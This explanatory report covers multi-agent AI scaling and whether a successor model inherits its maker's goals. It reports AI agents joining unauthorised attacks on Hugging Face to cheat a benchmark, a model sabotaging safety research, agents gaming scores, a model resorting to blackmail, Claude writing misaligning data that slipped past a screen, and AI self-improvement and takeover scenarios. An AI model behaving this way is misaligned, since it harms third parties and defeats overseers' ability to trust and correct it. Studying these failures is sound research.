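Anthropic's research system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test. The group was able to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

The group also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, based on Anthropic's finding that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A single agent might also have found the board members if it had received the same token budget and cleared its context after each company. Anthropic also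 found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Carlini's 16 agents produced a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Carlini designed the tests and the environment they worked in, but did not write the compiler's code.

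He did not report a comparison with one agent on the same budget. But every session began with an empty context, so the agents already relied on the project's files for a record of earlier work. A single agent running the same sessions one after another would have had the same kind of notes and tests. It would have needed about 32 weeks, assuming all 16 agents worked the whole time. The clearest benefit of running 16 at once was therefore speed.

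More sessions didn't remove all of the model's limits. According to Carlini, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile large projects, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce one at all. Opus 4.6 got further, but new features often broke old ones, and it failed to write one component that Linux needs to start on some machines. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

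Google's agents built a basic operating system in May 2026. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) quotes the company's figures of 93 subagents and 2.6 billion tokens, and Google puts the cost at $916.92. One agent could in principle have done the same work in sequence, in at most 47 days. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro could not do the task, so the choice of model seems to have mattered as well as the number of agents. The result is weak evidence of how reliably a group could repeat it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe it as one run of one task, reported by the company that ran it, although they credit Google for publishing the cost.

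The most impressive results are in mathematics. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind released two papers by Cogentic, a system of cooperating agents that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. One proves part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation into primes. Mathematicians use the class group to measure how far factorisation is from being unique. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the paper proves that part of this group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 in one family of these systems.

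Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for the prime 3 in 1971, but not for 5, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided the work and also used a second AI system, Aletheia 2. In November, however, Cogentic had produced six other papers with no human involvement after the first prompt, according to Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026). One of them gives a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers.

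Proofs are well suited to dividing among agents. An agent can use a lemma, an intermediate result, without reading its proof. Lean can check each lemma separately, so one agent's mistake need not spoil the others' work. A group can therefore combine many small successes into a proof that no single attempt would produce. But a single instance could also prove the lemmas one at a time and store them in a file. DeepMind has not reported how one instance of the same model would do with Cogentic's total budget, so the papers show what a group with a strong model can achieve, but not how much working as a group added.

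Groups of smaller models have also produced new mathematics. Google (2026) reports that teams running Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems, including one named after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. People still contributed to much of this kind of work. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* describes all its results, in fields from chemistry to software, as collaborations with human experts.

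### Shared notes and tools

A group of copies can keep improving without training if its members leave useful things for later instances. Anthropic gave one agent a faulty tool and had it try the tool dozens of times, then rewrite the tool's instructions. Later agents with the new instructions finished their tasks in 40 percent less time, according to a passage that Willison quotes. At that rate, a group with the same instances and weights could do about 1.7 times as many of those tasks in the same time.

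This kind of gain eventually runs out. Once the instructions prevent most mistakes, rewriting them again will save little, and a better description of one tool doesn't help with tasks that don't use it. To keep gaining, a group would have to keep finding new tools to improve.

Libraries can keep growing for longer because each addition may help with the next. A project on Reservoir, an index of software written in Lean, lets AI agents from different contributors add proofs to a shared collection. In less than two weeks, it gathered 2,349 verified proofs from eight people and an uncounted number of agents. The agents don't have to trust each other, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. But the number of proofs is a poor measure of their difficulty, so we can't infer from it how much more capable the group became.

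TrainExplorer's agents gained about five points from planning with a library of research papers. This is a more direct measurement, but people had written those papers. Copies that wrote their own library would first have to discover what to put in it.

Reading notes also uses tokens. In the compiler project, the agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, counting code and test results as well as notes. If 1,000 copies each read a 50,000-token summary before starting work, they use 50 million tokens before doing anything new. As the store of knowledge grows, copies also need better ways to find the relevant part, since each can hold only a limited amount in its context.

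Copies can use written notes to pass on facts, procedures, failed approaches and finished programs. Notes are less useful for skills the model can't learn from a description, which may explain why the compiler agents kept breaking old features even with extensive notes. A tool can sometimes substitute for a missing skill. For example, a model that is bad at long arithmetic can use a calculator written by another instance. A group with fixed weights can therefore extend its capabilities, but mostly where someone can turn the missing skill into a program or a set of instructions.

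An incident in July 2026 is strong evidence that hundreds of instances can share information and work towards a common end without anyone planning it. During a test at OpenAI, about 700 agents joined unauthorised attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an effort to cheat on a benchmark. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that METR's investigators found more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The incident doesn't show that the agents used their tokens efficiently, since nobody compared them with a smaller group on the same total budget.

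### How much faster can a larger group finish?

Even when a group does nothing that one instance couldn't eventually do, finishing sooner can matter a great deal. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the basic limit on this benefit. Suppose a share $f$ of a job can be split evenly among $n$ copies, while the rest has to happen in sequence. The group finishes faster than one copy by a factor of

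$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If copies can split 90 percent of a job, 100 of them finish it 9.2 times as fast as one copy would. Adding more copies can't make the job go more than 10 times as fast, because they don't shorten the remaining tenth.

| Share of the job that copies can split | Speed-up with 10 copies | Speed-up with 100 copies | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
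| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Anthropic's research system seems to be near the favourable end of this table. Running three to five subagents at once, each using three or more tools at the same time, cut research time by up to 90 percent, a tenfold speed-up. If the system ran 15 searches at once, that speed-up would mean about 96 percent of the work could be done in parallel.

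Carlini's project shows how quickly the share of parallel work can change. At first, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they were no better than one agent. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel and the new one for a random selection of files, so that different agents found different bugs. The agents' speed depended on a person finding a way to split the task, which a replicating system would have to do for itself.

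The sequential part may also lie outside the agents' work. Anthropic reports that when the number of code changes its staff and systems merged each day grew more than tenfold, the software for tracking those changes became its biggest development bottleneck. The company replaced it in five months. A group can therefore raise its own limit by improving whatever everyone is waiting for, although some waits, such as for a physical experiment, may be much harder to shorten.

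Amdahl's formula leaves out the cost of coordination. If each extra copy adds a share $c$ of the original job's length, for example because the lead agent has to read another report, the time taken becomes

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{n} + cn$$

The time to finish is shortest at $n = \sqrt{f/c}$. With $f$ = 0.9 and $c$ = 0.001, the best size is 30 copies, which finish about 6.3 times as fast as one. A hundred copies would be only 4.8 times as fast. Coordination time rises more steeply if every copy has to communicate with every other, because eight copies form 28 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Several layers of lead agents can reduce the number of messages, but each layer condenses the information and may lose some of it.

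Fred Brooks made a similar argument about human programmers in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested the idea with groups of AI agents that built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, each agent used more, so doubling a group of eight more than doubled the total. Eight is unlikely to be the best size for every project, because that depends on the task and how the agents communicate. Google's operating system project, for example, used 93 agents.

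These formulas assume the job stays the same size. But a group may use more copies to take on a larger job, such as testing 1,000 drugs instead of ten. The part that copies can split then grows, while the sequential part may hardly change. Amdahl's law therefore severely limits how much sooner a group can finish one job, but it limits how many jobs the group can do much less. Epoch AI expects that most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but it calls the actual fraction an open problem.

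### Do 100 times as many researchers make 100 times the progress?

A replicating system might use its copies for research, including research on better AI. Researchers working at the same time often have the same idea or pursue the same dead end, so doubling their number may not double their progress. Economists describe this with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Most growth models put $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. At 0.75 they make it 32 times as fast, and at 0.25 only about three times.

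Nobody knows $\lambda$ well. One way to estimate it is to compare patents with research spending across firms or industries. But patents vary enormously in value, and firms may spend more on research because they already expect more discoveries, so forecasters of AI progress often have to rely on judgement.

Long-run data on technological progress can't settle the value of $\lambda$ either. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed a period in which computing performance per dollar rose a million-fold while the research workforce grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of performance for 4.2 doublings of researchers, a ratio of 4.8. With steady growth, the equation implies that this ratio equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$. A $\lambda$ of 1 with a $\phi$ of 0.79 fits the data, but so does a $\lambda$ of 0.5 with a $\phi$ of 0.90. If the number of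 copies suddenly rose 100-fold, progress would at first speed up 100-fold with the first pair of values and tenfold with the second.

Estimates of $\lambda$ from human researchers may also be wrong for AI. Exact copies tend to make the same mistakes and would probably have many of the same ideas, which would lower $\lambda$. But a growing human field may have to recruit less able people, while every copy is as able as the first. Copies can also read a shared record of failed experiments almost as soon as someone writes it. Which effects are larger probably depends on how well the group assigns different work to different copies.

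Shulman also argued that a system with twice as many computers can gain more by using some of them to train a larger model than by just running two instances that do different jobs, because the training improves every instance it runs. Better software has a similar advantage, since it can immediately improve the work of all the chips the system already has, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made later.

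The computation used to train a model like Qwen3 could also run about 68,000 copies of it for a year. As a rough illustration, suppose a system has 20 times that much computation. If it uses everything to run copies, it can run 1.36 million for a year. It could instead use half for a training run ten times as large as the original. If the new model has about three times as many parameters, the other half can run about 215,000 copies of it for a year. At the ratio Jones found in board games, each of these would be worth about 15 old copies, so together they would match about 3.2 million old copies.

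By this estimate, training would be worth more than twice as much as copying. The result depends heavily on Jones's ratio, which may not hold for research. The new model also can't contribute until its training is finished, and the system would need enough data and expertise for a much larger training run. With less extra computation, or a deadline of a few weeks, copying could easily be the better choice.

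## Does a newly trained model keep the goals of the AI that trained it?

Training does not reliably pass on the goals of the AI that runs it. It adjusts a model's weights until the outputs score well, and many different goals can produce equally good scores. An AI that trains a more capable successor might therefore end up with a rival. The size of the risk depends on the method, because a fine-tuned copy starts with all of its maker's goals, while a model from another developer may share none of them.

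### How a goal can change in training

In his paper on self-improvement, Salib imagines an AI that people train to make paper clips by rewarding it for each one. The AI always makes them by bending metal, and it learns to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. An agent that bends $b$ clips and casts $c$ in moulds earns a reward of $b + c$. An agent that wants to maximise $b$ earns as much as one that wants to maximise $b + c$ as long as neither casts any, so training on this reward cannot select for one goal over the other.

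A successor is worth training because it may find strategies its maker never found. Suppose an AI whose goal is to bend metal trains a successor. The successor might discover that casting is faster, earn large rewards for it and learn to pursue casting above everything else. It would be an improvement as measured by reward, but it would use up the metal without bending any of it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that was correlated with reward in training and keeps pursuing it when doing so no longer earns reward.

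Salib also considers a maker and a successor that share a single reward function, stored in one place, so that both always receive the same score. This doesn't help the maker, because it learned to value bending rather than the score.

The standard demonstration is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Salib describes. They trained an agent to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest took one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth picking up. The researchers then moved the agent to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Salib concludes that it had learned to value keys at least as much as chests. The agent still opened the chests, so the mistake did little harm. An AI training a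 successor would have more reason to worry if the successor's new goal led it to neglect the old one.

Language models can make a similar mistake. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, so a maker that checked each one separately would have found nothing wrong. The models were then tested in contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate. In the tests on gender equality, the share of misaligned answers, which had been 0.6 to 3.4 percent depending on the model, rose to between 29.2 and 51.1 percent.

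Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the normal result of training capable agents with rewards. Many goals correlate with any given reward, so a learner's first successes will probably come from pursuing one of them, and building on that goal may be easier than starting again. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People can plan their morning around food far more easily than around how many descendants they will have. Finally, developers tend to discard agents that aim directly at the reward, because such agents often cheat to get it.

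The argument about first successes is weaker for language models, because they learn about goals from text before they receive any reward. The intended goal may therefore be among the easiest for them to learn. However, training can only correct a model in situations that come up during training, and a more capable successor will be able to act in situations its maker did not foresee.

### What each route carries over

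| Route | What the successor gets from its maker | Main risk to the maker's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a new model | Whatever the training data and rewards convey | It learns a different goal that earns the same reward |
| Fine-tuning a copy | All the maker's weights, which training then changes | Training in one skill also changes other behaviour |
| Distilling the maker into another model | The maker's responses to a limited set of prompts | It picks up some of the maker's traits and misses others |
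| Adopting another developer's model | Written instructions | It has goals of its own, which may conflict with the instructions |

A lightly fine-tuned copy should be the safest of these for the maker, since most of what shaped its goals is still in place, but light training usually brings only a small gain in capability. As the maker trains the copy for longer and rewards it for finding its own strategies, the risk gets closer to that of a new model. Adopting an existing model can bring a large gain at once, but the maker has had no influence on that model's goals.

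### When fine-tuning changes more than one skill

Narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. One of the researchers describes control experiments in a talk about the work, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on insecure code mostly did not when users had asked for it and explained why. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

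The control with the willing users is the most informative because the model learned to write insecure code there too, but without betraying the user. The model that was trained to betray users seems to have learned what kind of assistant would do that, and to have acted like that assistant everywhere. Similarly, if a maker fine-tunes a copy to be better at hacking or deceiving outsiders, the copy could learn to be deceptive in general and deceive its maker too.

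*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers an explanation. A model can represent both "write bad code" and "be bad", but "be bad", the more general of the two, fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. The model learned the narrow version only when training included a penalty for moving its outputs away from the original model's. An AI could apply the same penalty when it fine-tunes a copy, but this would also limit how much the copy can improve.

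Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment, as can training a model to imitate bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows this in reasoning models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training, then tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic let it help with that work in a real codebase. This case is closer to what a replicating system would do, because rewarding success at coding is a natural way to train a more capable successor.

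The effect also seems less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly switch the model between misaligned and aligned. A maker could therefore probably repair an altered copy, but the next round of training might undo the repair.

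An AI might try to avoid bad examples by training a copy only on its own outputs. In one method, self-distillation, a model answers a prompt with extra context, such as feedback from a user, and then learns to give the same answer without that context. The improved model becomes the teacher for the next round. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) applied self-distillation to two models with 14 billion parameters, using 20 harmful requests that both had refused or answered safely. The extra context was one word of praise, "Excellent".

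Over repeated rounds, both models became much more willing to help with harmful requests in general. On a test of 440 such requests, none used in training, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3. Replacing the praise with "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect. Scores on mathematics and following instructions held up, so a maker that watched only those scores would have missed the change. Larger Qwen3 models changed more than smaller ones.

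These figures come from the point in training when the models behaved worst. Harmless prompts caused the problem when the researchers selected them with a misaligned model's help, but not when they were randomly generated. Complying with harmful requests is also a loss of restraint, which may be easier to cause than a new goal. Even so, the experiment undermines the idea that a model learning only from itself must stay the same.

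### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a maker can choose which of the teacher's outputs the student sees and still pass on traits that those outputs never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

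In their experiments, it worked only if the student started from the same model as the teacher or from one that behaved very similarly. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let $d$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights. For a given text, let $J$ be the matrix that says how a small change in the weights changes the outputs, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about $Jd$. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top} J d$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The dot product of this change with $d$ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

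$$d^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J d\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If a student starts from the same model as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, never moves its weights away from the teacher's at first, and usually moves them closer. Those weights also affect what the student says about other subjects, such as cats. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, so imitation may move its weights away from the teacher's.

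*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced subliminal learning with seven new training tasks, so it isn't peculiar to number sequences. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the open-weight models it tested, the effect occurred only when the student learned through an adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier, and disappeared when training could change all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about animals when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 percent when it was empty. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with adapters of this kind. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works,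 so it is unclear whether the same limit explains the results with GPT models.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when each student teaches the next. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the same base model, on number sequences from the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, an average drop of about 10 percent per generation after the first. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter. A lineage with a less suitable teacher lost the trait at the start.

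The tenth-generation models never mentioned owls when the researchers removed the system prompt, yet their internal activity still showed the trait on every prompt. A maker that tested a successor only by its behavior could therefore wrongly conclude that a trait had disappeared. The internal test would not have helped much unless the maker already knew what to look for, because the researchers built that test from models they had trained to like owls.

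Evidence on whether traits pass between different models is mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says researchers do not observe subliminal learning between teachers and students from different starting models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which it does happen if the prompts cover a wide enough range of subjects. Ordinary responses may convey much more about a trait than numbers do, since they can show it indirectly in many ways.

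Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* gives an example from larger models. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to 10,000 prompts. Although the teacher had a different starting model, the student showed two of its habits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. It showed neither when other developers' models had written the responses. The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses doubted the date less often than its teacher but blackmailed more often. A third habit, showing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, hardly depended on which model was the teacher.

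The blackmail apparently came from Gemini's tendency to play roles. Using another model's responses to the role-playing prompts, about 5 percent of the total, removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that deletion was similarly weak for most of the traits they studied in another model. A maker that wanted to pass on its skills without one of its flaws would need to replace the bad examples with better ones, not just remove them.

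Even successful imitation may be shallow. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* finds that training on another model's responses often makes a student less capable, probably because the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style. A small amount of unrelated training in the student's old style restores most of its ability. If the goals a student learned from its teacher were as shallow as its new style, later training could remove them just as easily.

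### Passing on one trait and passing on a set of goals

In these experiments, researchers chose one trait and measured how often the student showed it. But a maker needs its successor to share every trait that matters to the maker. If there are 20 such traits, and each passes on independently with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that the successor gets all of them is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. In practice, the traits are not fully independent. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits tend to pass on together, at least between models with the same starting point. This improves the odds of passing on a set of related goals, but a trait the maker wants to pass on can also bring unwanted ones with it.

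An AI with several goals also has to weigh them against each other, which a model that simply likes owls does not. For example, an AI that wants to make money without breaking the law has to decide how much legal risk to take for a given profit. Two models with the same two goals could act very differently if they weigh them differently. No one has shown that distillation passes on a whole system of priorities. Some of the Gemini student's habits were weaker than its teacher's and others were stronger, which suggests that it may not.

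An AI might do better if it deliberately tried to shape its successor. The most direct evidence that AI can do this comes from Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. To stress-test Anthropic's safety systems, they instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass an automated screen. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

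The experiment shows that an AI can deliberately change another model's character, and that harmless-looking data can be enough. It is much weaker evidence that an AI can pass on its goals. A model can be misaligned in countless ways, and Claude could succeed by producing any of them, whereas an AI that wants its successor to value bent metal has to produce that particular goal and avoid all the others. The target was also a small model, and Claude was carrying out an assigned task, which need not have had anything to do with its own goals.

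An AI that adopts another developer's model can pass on its goals in writing instead of training them into the weights. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that for half the pairs of models it tested, a goal that one model had recorded in its memory was at least as effective when a different model took over. Written goals can therefore survive a change of model, but only if the new model acts on them. Agents also drift from their goals over long runs, and once the written goals lose their influence, the new model is guided only by its own developer's training.

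### Is the problem easier for an AI than for people?

Salib argues that AIs would find it roughly as hard to align a successor as people find it to align an AI. An AI does seem to have an advantage, because it might be able to read the reward function that trained it and give its successor the same one. But if the AI has misgeneralised, its real goals differ from the reward. It would have to find them in its own weights before it could train a successor to share them, and people have not solved that problem either.

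One commenter on Ladish's post, *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, expects AIs to find alignment substantially easier than humans do. Any training process produces some kinds of mind more readily than others, and the commenter thinks two such processes will produce minds and goals much more like each other than like a human's. An AI that wanted a new model to share its goals would then need a result close to what training tends to produce anyway, while people need an unusual one.

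Different companies' models make the same mistakes, which is some evidence of this resemblance. But similar AIs can still conflict. The AI that bends metal and the AI that casts it are far more like each other than like a person, and they still compete for the same metal. The commenter's argument works best for an AI whose goals are so common among trained models that a successor would probably acquire them by default. It is weak for an AI with unusual goals or goals that refer to itself.

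Salib's comparison also leaves out an advantage AIs have over people that doesn't depend on reading weights. An AI can start its successor from its own weights, so the two begin with the same goals and training only has to avoid changing them. People can't start an AI from a human brain. Additional training could still change the goals, as Salib says, but keeping an existing goal may be much easier than describing it and teaching it from scratch.

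An AI can also experiment on copies of itself. It could fine-tune a thousand copies in slightly different ways, put each one in the same situations as the unaltered original, and keep the version whose choices the original most often approved of. The original wouldn't need to know what its goals were, because its judgments would reflect them. Human developers also judge their models' behaviour, but they can't run thousands of copies of the person whose values they want the model to share.

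This approach is limited by the situations it includes. A successor that passes 10,000 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of three in 10,000, or 300 failures a day if it makes a million decisions a day. The real rate could be even higher if the tests differed from real use, or if the successor recognised them as tests. A more capable successor may also make choices that the original can't evaluate, just as people may struggle to judge the work of an AI more capable than they are.

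Other tools could supplement such tests. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a way to look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. One teacher produces datasets for different tasks, and each is used to fine-tune the same base model. The resulting weight changes differ by task, but the teacher's trait pushes them all in the same direction, so the trait shows up in what the changes have in common. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict how a model will go wrong by examining its training data before training begins. Editing the data in response often improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved.

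### What AI agents can already do

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic began to test how well AI agents do alignment research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem much like the one a maker faces, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

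$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

The last score in the formula is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In these tests, models with half a billion and four billion parameters judged which of two chatbot responses was better. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

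*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to testing an AI that aligns its successor. In the study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and power-seeking. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

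This is strong evidence that an AI can, with few resources, correct known faults in a model somewhat more capable than itself, but weaker evidence that it can pass on its goals. People chose the ten faults and supplied the audit, and 65 percent was the best of many attempts to raise the score on that same audit. The early version had already had some alignment training. The two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so the result may not extend to a successor far more capable than its maker. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a maker would probably do next to make its successor more capable.

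A replicating system trying to pass on its own goals would have to write its own audit to check for them. In the main experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on smaller models, methods that improved the score on only one test did not carry over to others, so the audit would have to measure each goal in several ways. If the system could not identify exactly what its goals were, it might leave some out of the audit, and nothing in the process would then protect them.

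Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one response at a time and watching the score. An AI that assigned this work to copies of itself could have the same problem, because a copy told to raise a score might do so without making the successor any more faithful.

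More careful research might still mislead the maker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents with no wish to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and so produce a convincing but false case that the next model is safe. The danger is greatest for questions without a clear test, such as whether a successor would stay loyal once it had more power than its maker. Exact copies of the maker would tend to share the errors they were checking for, and using other developers' models would mean trusting reviewers whose goals the maker did not choose.

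## Would an AI that wants to keep its goals copy itself instead of training a successor?

An AI that cares about its goals has good reason to copy itself if the copies have a fair chance of achieving those goals and it can't tell whether a successor would share them. If copying offers little, even a risky successor may be the better choice. The AI can also use its copies to test a successor, or improve itself without changing its weights. This all applies only to an AI that wants to keep its goals, and today's models may not.

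### Which ability comes first?

The usual argument that advanced AI endangers people has three premises. A very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, and making it share its maker's goals is hard. Salib points out that none of these premises requires the maker to be human. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. The maker tries to disable it, but the new system destroys the maker first.

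In Salib's account, whether an AI would act on this danger depends on when it becomes able to improve itself, to see the risk that the improved system will have other goals, and to align that system with its own goals. He considers all six orders in which these abilities could arrive.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
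| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Whether an AI improves itself depends mostly on which of the other abilities it already has when it becomes able to do so. It goes ahead if it can align a successor, and it waits if it can see the risk but not remove it. This makes two of Salib's ratings hard to reconcile. An AI that learns to see the risk, then to align, then to improve itself ends up in the same position as one that learns to align before it sees the risk. Both would improve themselves immediately, yet he rates the danger as low in one case and high in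 the other.

Salib thinks "see the risk, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because AI systems usually master easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs enough skill in machine learning to go beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than one with the right goals. A researcher trying to build a system with the right goals will therefore probably find some with the wrong goals first.

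The evidence fitted this ranking when Salib first posted the paper in May 2023. Most people could understand the risk, only a few could advance AI, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. Salib predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide, because they would want to solve alignment before going further. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online post, makes the same argument but concludes, more strongly, that a rapid takeoff by a misaligned AI is impossible unless that AI can solve alignment itself.

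Agents in 2026 have each of the three abilities in part, although the ranking treats each as something an AI either has or lacks. They can explain the risk, fine-tune small models, and correct known faults in a model slightly more capable than themselves. An AI in that position has no clear point at which to stop and wait.

Improvement may also require less self-knowledge than Salib assumes. A program could try thousands of changes to a training method and keep the ones that raise a test score, without representing its own goals. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but leaves them out of his argument, which concerns AIs that act for reasons. If much of AI research turns out to be trial and error of this kind, his argument will cover only a small part of it.

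METR's findings at Anthropic show that the predicted plateau has not appeared. But this hardly tests the prediction, because people still decide whether to train the next model.

Salib adds that the dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. If AIs found it easier to align a successor than to improve themselves, alignment would have to be easy, and people would probably solve it soon too. But that conclusion doesn't follow if AIs have advantages that people lack, such as being able to start a successor from their own weights. An AI might then learn to pass on its goals while people still couldn't give it theirs.

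### How much risk is worth taking?

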